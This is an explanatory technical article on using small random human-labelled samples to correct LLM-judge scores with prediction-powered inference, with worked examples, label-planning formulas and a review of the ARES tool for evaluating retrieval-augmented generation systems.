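# Correcting LLM judges with small human samples: evaluation tools and reported results

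## How a few human labels correct an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades outputs or labels texts in place of a person. It might mark a chatbot's answer right or wrong, pick the better of two summaries, or sort news articles by topic. Software teams use judges to test products before a release, and researchers use them to score experiments. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) points out that published papers on AI and human-computer interaction now include significance tests run directly on judge scores.

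LLM judges are attractive because they cost less than human labelling. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 1,019 recorded runs of computer-using agents, AI systems that operate a browser, phone or desktop. The labelling took roughly 800 hours of human work. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate of the 27 judges they tested, graded the same runs for about $100.

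An LLM judge makes mistakes, but a small sample of items labelled by both humans and the judge can correct for them. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) averages the judge's scores over many items, then adds the mean human-minus-judge difference from the small sample.

### Why grading more items does not help

The average of a judge's scores can be wrong because of sampling error or bias. Sampling error comes from the chance selection of items and shrinks as the set grows, while bias stays the same size. For pass/fail verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the bias of the raw average in terms of the judge's error rates. The expression simplifies to the share of items the judge wrongly passes minus the share it wrongly fails, so it does not depend on the number of items. A judge that errs on 15% of items has no bias if its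 errors split evenly between the two kinds, but if it wrongly passes 12% and wrongly fails 3%, its average is nine percentage points too high.

LLM judges mostly err by accepting bad output. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models checked feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

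Newer models also tend to err toward acceptance. Across the 27 judges that Sun and colleagues tested, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones three to one, and about two to one for the strongest judges. A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will overstate the agents' success rate. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right verdict on 89.7% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash on 87.0%, but their error rates in the same results imply that Opus would overstate the success rate by about 2.5 percentage points and Gemini 3 Flash by about 10.

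The judge's prompt can also introduce bias. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment that held the graded answers fixed and varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the example verdicts in the prompt. A skew towards "yes" raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark, while an equal skew towards "no" caused no comparable distortion.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures a judge's bias on human labels and subtracts it. Using a better judge reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that even a strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers being compared swapped places. Voting among judges helps little because they tend to fail on the same items. In Sun and colleagues' test, a majority vote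 of three top judges beat the best single judge by about one point.

One option is to drop the judge and use only the human labels. If the sample is random, their average is an unbiased estimate of what the same labellers would have given the whole set, but it is imprecise. With 100 labels and a pass rate near 71%, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends roughly nine points either way, and halving it takes four times as many labels. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) describe human-only evaluation as unbiased with a large variance, and automatic-only evaluation as biased with a tiny variance. PPI combines the two types of evaluation.

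### The corrected estimate

Let Y stand for a human score and F for a judge score. There are n labelled items, which have both, and N unlabelled items, which have only F. In the form that Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, use for model evaluation, the estimate of the mean human score is:

estimate = λ × (mean of F over the N unlabelled items) + (mean of Y − λF over the n labelled items)

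The tuning weight λ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the judge's scores count. At λ = 0 the estimate is just the average of the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is plain PPI. The version that chooses λ from the data is called PPI++.

Rearranging the terms makes the logic easier to see:

estimate = (human mean) + λ × (judge mean on unlabelled items − judge mean on labelled items)

If the judge passes a larger share of the unlabelled items than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample probably contains slightly worse answers than average, and the formula raises the human mean to compensate. Over repeated random samples, the two judge means are equal on average, even if the judge is flawed, so the bracketed term averages to zero. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, though a bad judge makes it less precise.

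The variance has one part for each set of items:

variance = λ² × Var(F) / N + Var(Y − λF) / n

Unlabelled items are cheap, so N is usually large and the first part small. The second part depends on how much the human score still varies after subtracting λ times the judge score. Human labels alone have variance Var(Y) / n, and the judge earns its place only if the whole expression comes out below that. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, derive the weight that makes it smallest:

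best λ = Cov(Y, F) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(F)]

In practice the team estimates this from its own data. When the judge and the humans use different scales, say 0–100 and 0–1, λ adjusts for the difference, and Gao and colleagues note that it then need not stay between 0 and 1.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has 1,100 chatbot answers. Humans label 100 of them, drawn at random, and an LLM judge grades all 1,100. The judge passes 82% of the 1,000 unlabelled answers. On the 100 labelled answers, the judge passes 80 and the humans pass 71. They agree on 68 passes and 17 fails. The other 15 are 12 false passes, where only the judge passes the answer, and 3 false fails, where only the humans do.

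With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.82 + (0.71 − 0.80) = 0.73. The judge appears to overrate the labelled answers by nine points, so the correction subtracts that amount from 0.82.

The variance calculation starts with the human-minus-judge difference on each labelled answer, which is −1 for the 12 false passes, +1 for the 3 false fails and 0 for the other 85. These differences have a variance of 0.15 − 0.09² = 0.1419. The judge's verdicts on the unlabelled answers have a variance of 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.1476/1,000 + 0.1419/100, or about 0.00157, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.040. Human labels alone give a variance of 0.71 × 0.29/100, or 0.00206, and a standard error of 0.045.

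Effective sample size expresses that gain as the number of human labels that would give the same precision without the judge. Here it is 0.2059/0.00157, or about 131, so the judge's 1,100 verdicts added as much precision as about 31 extra human labels. More verdicts would add little, because nearly all the remaining variance comes from the 100 labelled answers. Having the judge grade 10,000 unlabelled answers instead of 1,000 would only reduce the standard error from 0.0396 to 0.0379.

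Choosing a better λ makes the estimate more precise. Humans pass 68 of the 80 labelled answers that the judge passes (85%) and 3 of the 20 that it fails (15%). A pass from the judge therefore raises the chance of a human pass by 70 percentage points, whereas λ = 1 assumes an increase of 100. Dividing 0.70 by 1 + 100/1,000 gives a λ of about 0.64. The estimate becomes 0.71 + 0.64 × (0.82 − 0.80), or about 0.72, and the effective sample size rises to about 153.

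| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.82 | 0.012 | 0.80 to 0.84 | none (biased) |
| Human labels alone | 0.71 | 0.045 | 0.62 to 0.80 | 100 |
| PPI, λ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.040 | 0.65 to 0.81 | about 131 |
| PPI++, λ ≈ 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.037 | 0.65 to 0.79 | about 153 |

If the team had promised a pass rate of at least 75%, the judge's scores alone would have put it comfortably above that target. The other three rows leave it unclear whether the team met the target. The correction removes a false certainty, but the corrected interval is still about 14 points wide.

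Published figures may differ slightly from the results of these formulas. The rule in the PPI++ paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues computes Var(F) from all 1,100 judge scores, which gives a λ of 0.68 here but doesn't change the rounded estimate or effective sample size. Some versions also average the judge's scores over all items, labelled and unlabelled, which would change the 0.73 to 0.728. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of this choice on the variance as negligible when the labelled items are a random sample.

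The choice of λ matters more with a weaker judge. If the totals stay at 80 and 71, but 19 of the labelled answers are false passes and 10 are false fails, the bias is still nine points. With λ = 1, though, the effective sample size is only about 69, so the team would have done better to ignore the judge. With the best λ, about 0.24, it is about 105. According to Song and colleagues, when labelled items are a small fraction of the whole, plain PPI beats human labels alone only if twice the covariance between human and judge scores exceeds the variance of the judge scores. For pass/fail grading, this means the human pass rate must be more than 50 percentage points higher among answers the judge passes than among those it fails.

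In large samples, PPI++ is never less precise than using the human labels alone. This guarantee is weaker with few labels because the team must also estimate λ from them. Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels.

### What the labelled sample has to be

The correction assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of the items the team wants to score. It applies the judge's error on the labelled items to the unlabelled ones, and only random selection justifies that step. If the humans in the example had labelled the 100 shortest answers, and the judge had made 3 false passes and 3 false fails on them, the measured bias would be zero. The "corrected" estimate would stay at 0.82, and its confidence interval would not account for any bias on the longer answers.

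Song and colleagues used house-price data to test what happens when the chance of getting a label depends on the outcome itself. Every method they tried gave biased estimates, including the one that used only labelled data, so dropping the judge would not remove the bias. A team can handle unequal chances if it sets and records them, and design-based supervised learning (DSL) relies on this.

The human labels also need to come from the same set of items the team wants to score. Labels from last month's traffic, or from an earlier version of the chatbot, measure the judge's error on a different set of answers. The judge also has to return a usable verdict on every item, because discarding the items where it fails changes the set the team is measuring. In the study by Jain and colleagues, about 9.7% of the judges' outputs had missing or mismatched fields.

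A less visible danger is using the same human labels to tune a judge and to correct it. The theory treats the judge as fixed before anyone looks at the human-labelled sample. Song and colleagues show that training the predictive model on the same items that later correct it makes its errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. Their case is a trained model, but the same reasoning applies to someone who rewrites a judge's prompt until it agrees with 100 human labels and then uses those labels for the correction, so prompt tuning needs a separate set of labels.

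PPI also treats the human labels as correct. It estimates the average the labellers would have given if they had graded everything. If their instructions are poor, the corrected figure is a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Where the method came from

The idea is older than LLM judges. Survey statisticians have long used auxiliary data that is easy to collect to sharpen estimates from small samples. Simulation researchers use "control variates", which are quantities with a known average that correlate with the one being estimated. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied control variates to the evaluation of generated text. They used automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words that an output shares with a reference answer, and collected 10,000 human judgments on summaries and answers to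 questions. They then scaled the automatic score by its covariance with the human score, much as λ does.

Their estimator cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7–13%, and they proved that no unbiased estimator using the same metric could do better in the worst case. The savings were small partly because the metric correlated weakly with human judgments (0.31 for ROUGE on one question-answering system) and partly because the human annotators disagreed with each other, which no automatic score can fix.

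*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the approach its present name and extended it to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions. For a mean, its estimate is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator, as the paper acknowledges. *FAB-PPI* (2025) uses the older term "control variate" to relate this method to PPI++, which followed later in 2023. Plain PPI is a control variate with λ fixed at 1, while PPI++ estimates λ from the data. For a simple average of scores, PPI++ is therefore largely the same as the scaled correction of 2018.

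Automatic scores had improved by the time Boyeau and colleagues used GPT-4 to supply the labels. They raised the effective sample size by up to 50%, compared with 8–15% in the 2018 experiments.

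## Planning the labels and predicting the saving

A team can predict how many human labels a judge will save before anyone starts labelling. The prediction needs the number of items humans will label (n), the number the judge will score (N) and the squared correlation between judge and human scores (ρ²). Arawjo recommends this formula:

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here N is the number of items the judge scores, including those that humans also label. In the variance formula above, it was the number of unlabelled items only. Putting the best λ into that formula gives the variance of the mean of the human labels alone, Var(Y)/n, multiplied by 1 − ρ²(1 − n/N). Dividing n by the same factor gives the effective sample size.

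The chatbot example had 100 labels, 1,100 judged answers and a ρ² of 0.38, so the formula gives 153, as before. The weaker judge had a ρ² of about 0.05, which gives 105. Both judges overrated the answers by nine points, but the formula does not include bias because the correction removes it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a 2026 test on student essays marked from 0 to 1,000, one judge averaged 189 points below the human scores and another 30 points above. A constant offset of either size would require no extra labels, but errors that vary from item to item lower ρ² and so increase the number of labels needed.

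### Working out how many labels to collect

Suppose humans label 30 of 300 judged items and ρ² is 0.4. The effective sample size is 30/(1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or about 47, so the judge adds the equivalent of 17 labels. Judging 3,000 items instead of 300 would raise the effective sample size only to about 50, and judging even more items could not raise it above 50.

Thirty labels combined with the judge's scores give an estimate as precise as 47 labels alone, so the team avoids collecting 17 of the 47, or 36%. In general, the fraction saved is ρ²(1 − n/N), which cannot exceed ρ².

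A team usually starts from the precision it wants. If it would need m labels without a judge, it needs this many with one:

n = m(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²m/N)

To estimate the chatbot's pass rate to within seven percentage points either way, the team would need about 161 human labels without the LLM judge. With the judge's verdicts on 1,100 answers and a ρ² of 0.38, it would need 106.

Since ρ² is unknown before labelling, Arawjo suggests taking it from an earlier validation of a similar judge or trying a range of values. In this example the team would need 133 labels at a ρ² of 0.2 and 87 at 0.5. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) plans for statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. The judge rates everything, humans rate a subsample, and the expected variance of the combined estimate determines how many ratings of each kind the study needs.

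The plausible range for ρ² is wide. Arawjo assembled five sets of judge scores with matching human labels. The correlation was 0.82 for app-store reviews and 0.73 for privacy ratings, but 0.24 for Chatbot Arena comparisons, 0.22 for translations and 0.11 for conference acceptance decisions. Squaring these correlations gives maximum label savings of 67%, 53%, 6%, 5% and 1%. Four of the five correlations pool several models, many of them small, so a single strong judge might do better. Even so, a ρ² measured on one task is not a reliable estimate for another.

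The right correlation also depends on the analysis. For a pass rate or a mean score, it is the correlation between the raw judge and human scores. For a paired comparison, where two systems answer the same questions, it is the correlation between the judge's and the humans' score differences. A judge's scores may correlate well with human scores for each system because both reflect how hard the questions are, yet help little in telling which system answered better. For tests based on ranks, Arawjo advises treating the predicted effective sample size as an upper bound, because the relevant correlation falls as the true difference grows.

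### What a reported saving measures

Studies express the same improvement on different scales. The table assumes that judged items far outnumber labelled ones.

| ρ² | Gain in effective sample size | Labels avoided at equal precision | Reduction in interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| 0.40 | 67% | 40% | 23% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 50% | 29% |
| 0.60 | 150% | 60% | 37% |

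A 50% larger effective sample means 33% fewer labels. It requires a ρ² of at least 0.33, or 0.37 if humans label a tenth of the judged items. Boyeau and colleagues' gain of up to 50% is in effective sample size, so it amounts to at most 33% fewer labels, compared with the 7–13% that Chaganty and colleagues saved.

Savings can also be reported as a reduction in error. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) combined ordinary human labels with a smaller number of expert ones. In two simulated settings, this reduced the root-mean-square error, a measure of an estimate's typical error, by 10% and 17% compared with using only the expert labels. The corresponding variance ratios were 1.21 and 1.46. If variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these ratios are equivalent to having 21% and 46% more expert labels, or to needing 17% and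 32% fewer for the same precision. These figures exclude the cost of the ordinary labels.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the scale. Suppose a team used to collect two labels on each of 100 items and now collects one label on each of 70, using a judge to make up the lost precision. The team now collects 65% fewer labels, but dropping the second labeller accounts for 100 of the 130 labels saved. The 78% saving reported for ARES, a tool for scoring retrieval-augmented generation systems, is also relative to a more expensive labelling scheme.

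Labels used to develop the judge also count toward the total. In the chatbot example, the judge reduced the number of labels needed from 161 to 106, a saving of 55. If the team used another 50 labels to tune the judge's prompt, it saved only five labels on this evaluation and would have to reuse the judge to save more.

### How good a judge has to be

Arawjo tested the formula with simulations for evalstats. Each simulated study had 1,000 judged items and 15 to 200 human labels. The simulations varied the judge's quality, the size of the true effect and the shape of the judge's errors. The multiplier is the number of labels a human-only test would need to match the corrected test's power, divided by the number the corrected test uses.

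| ρ² | Multiplier from the formula | Multiplier in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 to 1.25 | 1.06 in the worst case |
| 0.4 | 1.47 to 1.65 | 1.57 on average, 1.36 at the lowest |
| 0.6 | 1.92 to 2.44 | about 2.3 |

The formula predicts the average gain well, but individual designs can fall short of it. With a weak judge, the shortfall can cancel nearly all the gain. Arawjo therefore recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. For pass/fail verdicts, these thresholds correspond to about 0.6 and 0.43 on Cohen's κ, which measures agreement corrected for chance. The chatbot judge agreed with humans on 85% of answers, but its κ was 0.60 and its ρ² was just under the 0.4 target.

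These thresholds are rules of thumb. Seventeen extra effective labels may not justify building and checking a judge if humans could label 17 more items in an afternoon. The same proportional gain matters more when each label takes a specialist an hour.

The software's minimum of 15 human labels and its recommended target of 30 both apply to each condition (each model, prompt or group under comparison). Comparing eight prompts at the recommended target would therefore take 240 labels.

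Small samples can make a judge look perfect. If the judge and the humans agree on all 30 labelled items, the measured variance of their differences is zero, and PPI treats the judge as error-free. A judge that errs on 5% of items would still agree with the humans on all 30 about one time in five. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per condition, one false pass and one false fail, and disclosing them.

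### Drawing the labelled sample

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests how well random selection protects an estimate from deliberately bad judges. The simulations shifted every judge's scores upward, made the judges' errors highly correlated, or reversed the relationship between their scores and the truth on about 8% of items. The intervals remained valid in all three cases because they relied on randomised human checks. The judges' accuracy affected only the number of labels needed. The method also suits a team that wants to keep labelling until its interval is narrow enough, because its guarantee holds whenever the team stops, while ordinary intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance.

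Plain PPI can give a wrong estimate when a team labels a disproportionate number of the answers that the judge failed, as teams are often tempted to do. Suppose humans in the chatbot example label 50 answers that the judge passed and 50 that it failed. At the error rates found earlier, they would pass 85% of the first group and 15% of the second. Both the humans and the judge would then pass 50% of the sample, so the measured bias would be zero and plain PPI would leave the estimate at 0.82. Weighting each group by its share of all the answers corrects this and gives 0.82 × 0.85 + 0.18 × 0.15, or about 0.72.

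In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators labelled 168 images, seven for each combination of experimental condition and judge score. After reweighting, the judge's scores averaged 0.067 below the human ones. Without reweighting, the bias measured in one condition would have been off by more than 0.38.

Deliberately sampling some items more heavily than others can be efficient. Kim recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of items where the judge predicts human scores poorly, and some methods choose items by the model's confidence. A team that did not record each item's chance of selection has to model the selection afterwards. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, 2026) combines human ratings collected under sampling bias with ratings from simulated personas. A good enough model of the selection is one way to make its estimate valid.

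Arawjo also simulated undisclosed selection, such as labelling only suspicious or borderline items. When no effect exists, a test at the usual 5% threshold should report one (a Type I error) 5% of the time. With non-random labelling, the average rates for the nine corrected tests were still between 4.7% and 6.3%, but the highest rates were much higher than with random labelling. For the Friedman test, which compares ranks across several conditions, the highest rate rose from 12% to 59%. A comparison has some protection that a single pass rate lacks, because a selection effect common to both sides partly cancels.

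A quick way to check whether the sample was random is to compare the judge's average scores on the labelled and unlabelled items. In the chatbot example these were 80% and 82%, a gap of about half a standard error. A gap of more than two standard errors suggests that the sample was not random, and evalstats then moves λ towards 1 so that the correction allows for more of the gap. A small gap does not prove that the sample was random, because the selection may depend on something the judge's score does not reflect.

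When a team compares systems that answer the same questions, humans should label every system's answer to each sampled question. If they label different questions for each system, the team has no differences between human scores on the same question and cannot apply the paired correction. When the team compares groups that contain different items, humans should label a random sample from each group.

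Each system also needs its own labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing one calibration sample across models can rank them in the wrong order with high apparent confidence. Suppose the judge passes 80% of model A's answers and 76% of model B's, while humans would pass 71% and 74%. Subtracting A's nine-point bias from both judge scores gives 71% and 67%, which wrongly ranks A above B.

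### Keeping the judge and the labels independent

Even informal prompt tuning, such as reading through the disagreements and adjusting the wording, needs its own labels. Arawjo suggests splitting off the tuning set at random before anyone looks at the data, or collecting it in a pilot.

Changing the prompt after measuring the judge's bias causes a different error, even if nobody consulted the labels when changing it. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, humans accepted 56.5% of 200 answers, while the judge accepted 55.5% with balanced example verdicts and 86% with the "yes"-skewed ones. A team that measured the bias with the balanced examples and then switched to the skewed ones would adjust 86% to 87%, further from the human rate of 56.5%. The team could keep its human labels, but it would have to run the new judge on every item, including the labelled ones.

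The labellers should not see the judge's verdicts. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbot conversations, annotators reviewed the items where they had disagreed with the judge, this time seeing its label and reasoning. Agreement rose from 0.79 to 0.97. The paper warns against treating 0.97 as an independent measure of agreement.

Rechecking only the disagreements distorts the result even when the labellers are blind. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), a recheck of 13 disagreements among 98 outputs changed 10 human labels to match the automated classifier, and κ rose from 0.713 to 0.936. Some of the original human labels may well have been wrong, but nobody looked for errors among the agreements, so agreement could only rise. In the chatbot example, a similar review might reverse the human labels on 9 of the 12 false passes and 2 of the 3 false fails. The human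 pass rate on the labelled answers would then rise from 71% to 78%, and the correction would shrink from nine points to two.

### When the human labels are wrong

Random errors in the human labels make any judge look worse and reduce the possible saving. On the ASAP essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the scores of two trained human raters correlated at only 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the essay task. The best LLM judges' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.69 with those of one of these raters. Squaring these correlations gives a maximum label saving of 26–48% for the LLM judges. Using the second human rater as the judge would save at most 38–59%.

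If errors in a numerical score are random and average to zero, the mean is still unbiased, and labelling 100 items once gives a more precise estimate than labelling 50 items twice. A team still needs to label some items twice to measure how closely the labellers agree.

With pass/fail labels, however, labelling errors can bias the estimate. If labellers wrongly reverse 10% of both passes and fails, a true pass rate of 71% appears as 66.8%, and PPI estimates the 66.8%. If the team knows the error rates, it can recover the true rate: (0.668 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.71. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes three cases. If human error is negligible, the team doesn't need to adjust for it. If the team has estimated the error rates from expert-reviewed examples, it can correct for them. If the error rates are unknown, the team generally cannot determine the true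 accuracy from one label per item, however many items it labels.

A majority vote helps when labellers make independent mistakes. With three such labellers in the example above, the apparent pass rate would be about 69.8%, much closer to 71%. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that a majority vote among three human coders raised measured agreement between models and humans by 0.08 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Reported agreement therefore depends partly on how a study combines its human labels.

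Majority voting fails when annotators all get the same items wrong. Chew and Williams showed this with DSL, which corrects regressions on machine-labelled text. They used about 116,000 Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had checked for personal attacks, and treated the combined judgement of a separate panel as the truth. The true regression coefficient for whether the commenter was logged in was −1.42. With majority-vote labels, DSL's estimates were off by 0.33 on average, and none of its 95% intervals contained the true value in 200 repetitions.

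For a simple proportion, the main problem was overconfident intervals. In Chew and Williams's middle simulated scenario, majority-vote labels shifted the estimated share of positive items by only about 0.1 percentage points on average, but the 95% intervals contained the true share 57% of the time.

The method uses three layers of labels. The automated system scores every item, two people label a random sample, and an expert reviews part of that sample, with each item's chance of selection known. The method uses the expert's labels to estimate a correction for the ordinary human labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the automated scores. On the Wikipedia data, the average error fell to 0.009 and the intervals contained the true value 97.5% of the time. Using only the expert labels was also valid but less precise. When the automated scores were weak and the human labels very noisy,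 the extra layer added almost nothing.

In the settings they tested, Chew and Williams found it practical for people to label 10–20% of the items and an expert to review 10–25% of those. The expert can concentrate on disagreements but must also review some items on which the labellers agreed, because the team cannot otherwise detect mistakes the labellers share. The expert's bias carries through to the final estimate.

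Without an expert, a team can try to infer each labeller's error pattern from the labels themselves. *BayesJudge* (2026) does this for a set of summaries rated by experts and crowdworkers. With one rater of each type, the method could barely distinguish the two patterns, and it needed at least two of each.

Teams cannot always get that much overlap. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem for old programming languages such as COBOL, where few experts remain to do the labeling. PPI can still work if each expert labels a different random set of items, but the team then cannot tell whether an expert's low scores come from strictness or from a difficult set. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a judge can stand in for a human annotator under these conditions. In its simulations, judges that were worse than the humans passed less than 5% of the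 time, and the pass rates barely changed as the number of items per annotator varied from one to all of them. No test that relies on human labels, including this one, can detect a bias that the humans and the judge share.

Labellers can disagree without any of them being wrong. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that rating criteria often allow several valid interpretations of the same item, while the usual procedure combines the ratings into a single "correct" one. The rule for combining them then affects what the study measures. If two of three labellers accept an answer, a majority vote counts it as a full pass and an average counts it as two-thirds of a pass. Over many such items, the two rules can produce different pass rates.

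## Scoring retrieval-augmented generation systems with ARES

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents instead of from memory alone. A retriever searches a collection for passages that match the user's question, and the model writes its answer from what the retriever found. A company might use RAG to answer customers' questions from its product manuals. Evaluators often score the retriever and the model separately, using three pass/fail criteria:

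- **Context relevance:** the retrieved passage contains what the question needs.
- **Answer faithfulness:** the answer neither adds to the passage nor contradicts it.
- **Answer relevance:** the answer responds to the question.

Suppose a customer asks how long a kettle's guarantee lasts, and the retriever finds the page about toasters. If the system correctly copies "two years" from that page, its answer is faithful to the passage, but the passage is irrelevant to the question, so the retriever is at fault.

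*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023; presented at NAACL 2024) describes a tool that uses trained judges to estimate all three scores, then corrects the estimates with PPI. Its version of answer relevance is close to correctness. In one example, the question is where a film character lived before committing two murders, and the answer "Los Angeles" fails because it is the wrong place, although it is on topic.

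### How ARES works

A team supplies passages from its own collection, at least five example questions with answers, and a human-labelled sample of about 150 items or more. The sample must include both passes and fails on each criterion. ARES then works in four steps.

1. **Write questions.** FLAN-T5 XXL, an open language model with 11 billion parameters, reads a passage and writes a question and an answer. ARES keeps the question only if a search for it returns the original passage first.
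2. **Make bad examples.** Half are "weak" negatives, which pair a question with a random passage or an answer taken from elsewhere. The other half are "strong" negatives, which are harder to spot. For context relevance, ARES uses another passage from the same document, or a similar passage found by keyword search. For the two answer criteria, FLAN-T5 writes an answer that contradicts the passage.
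3. **Train the judges.** ARES trains three copies of DeBERTa-v3-Large, a small language model with 304 million parameters, one for each criterion. Training stops after three rounds without improvement on the human-labelled sample.
4. **Score the systems.** The judges grade a large set of question, passage and answer triples from each RAG system. PPI corrects the averages and supplies 95% intervals, and ARES ranks the systems by the midpoints.

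ARES uses the same human labels to correct the judge and to decide when to stop training it. This reuse is risky in general but probably does little harm here, because training uses the labels only to choose among a handful of rounds.

The main alternative when ARES appeared was RAGAS, which prompts a general language model and needs no human labels. As *QuIM-RAG* (2025) explains, RAGAS measures faithfulness by splitting an answer into claims and calculating the share that the passage supports. It measures answer relevance by having a model write questions that the answer would fit and calculating how similar they are to the actual question. ARES requires more setup. Generating its synthetic data and training its models took several hours on GPUs with about 32 GB of memory. *CCRS* (2025), which proposes scoring RAG with prompts alone, describes the synthetic data, training and human labels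 as a significant upfront investment.

### Ranking mock systems

Saad-Falcon and colleagues needed systems of known quality, so they built mock ones from six public datasets. Four (NQ, HotpotQA, FEVER and WoW) cover question answering, fact-checking and dialogue based on Wikipedia. The other two, MultiRC and ReCoRD, test reading comprehension. For each dataset, they mixed good triples with bad ones, made by swapping in another passage or answer, to produce nine "systems" with success rates from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 percentage points. They left out faithfulness because these datasets have no human-labelled hallucinations.

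They compared each method's ranking with the true one using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so each misplaced pair lowers τ by about 0.06. The paper treats a τ above 0.9 as success, which allows one misplaced pair. Two criteria on six datasets give 12 rankings and 432 pairs, and the published τ values imply these totals:

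| Method | Average τ | Misplaced pairs out of 432 |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 0.83 | 37 |
| 150 human labels per system, no judge | 0.83 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge, with PPI | 0.86 | 30 |
| ARES judges without PPI | 0.88 | 25 |
| ARES judges with PPI | 0.92 | 17 |

Training the judges improved the rankings more than correcting them with PPI did. Before any correction, ARES's judges misordered 12 fewer pairs than RAGAS, and PPI corrected another eight. PPI raised τ in eight of the 12 rankings, by correcting one pair in each, and left it unchanged in the other four. The average gain across all 12 was about 0.04.

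Even that gain is hard to explain. Plain PPI with one labelled set adds the same number to every system's score, which cannot change their order, so the corrections must have differed between systems. According to ARES's tutorial, the software samples 300 examples from the labelled file, so it may have drawn a new sample for each system. New samples would add random noise to the ranking, but this would probably not improve it in all eight cases. The paper gives no other explanation.

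ARES did not always rank the systems best. RAGAS ranked them better than ARES on context relevance for ReCoRD (0.89 against 0.83) and on answer relevance for MultiRC (0.94 against 0.89). Human labels without a judge also ranked them better than ARES on answer relevance for FEVER (0.89 against 0.78) and ReCoRD (0.94 against 0.89).

ARES beat RAGAS by much more in judging accuracy than in ranking. On average, ARES's judges classified 83% of triples correctly for context relevance and 88% for answer relevance, compared with 23% and 74% for RAGAS. But the test favored ARES, whose judges had trained on bad examples made in much the same way as those in the test. ARES's scores are also less impressive than they look, because the mock systems were right 80% of the time on average, so a judge that passed everything would have scored about 80%.

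RAGAS reached an average τ of 0.87 on context relevance even though its accuracy was 23%. A judge can be wrong most of the time and still rank systems well if it makes the same mistakes on all of them. Mock systems guarantee this because they draw on the same kinds of good and bad triples and differ only in the proportions of each.

The RAGAS result is also dated, since it comes from version 0.0.18 running on GPT-3.5. *ragR* (2026) compared scores from a recent implementation of RAGAS-style metrics with those of two human annotators in three experiments of 30 questions each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were within 0.09 of the human averages in 10 of 12 comparisons.

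### How many labels ARES needs

The recommended minimum of 150 labels comes from a test on three of the datasets. With 150 labels, only one of six rankings passed the paper's τ threshold of 0.9, compared with two at 300 labels and four at 400. For context relevance on NQ, τ rose from 0.44 with 100 labels to 0.72 with 150, 0.89 with 300 and 1.0 with 400. The ARES package's instructions give a lower minimum of 50 examples but describe several hundred as ideal. With 50 labels, τ for context relevance was 0.44 to 0.61.

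Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried replacing the human labels with 500 from GPT-4. τ fell by 0.05 to 0.17 in five of six rankings and stayed at 1.0 in the other. The *Datasets* page of ARES's documentation calls the human-labelled set optional because the software can generate labels by machine. With machine labels, though, any bias in GPT-4 carries over into the corrected scores.

### What the 78% saving compares

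The paper reports that ARES needs 78% fewer human labels than the usual approach. ARES used one set of 300 labels for all nine mock systems, while the usual approach required 150 labelled outputs from each system, or 1,350 in total.

This figure depends on the number of systems, not on the quality of the judge. With one system, the same method would need 300 labels, twice the baseline's 150. With two systems the totals would be equal, and with 20 the saving would be 90%.

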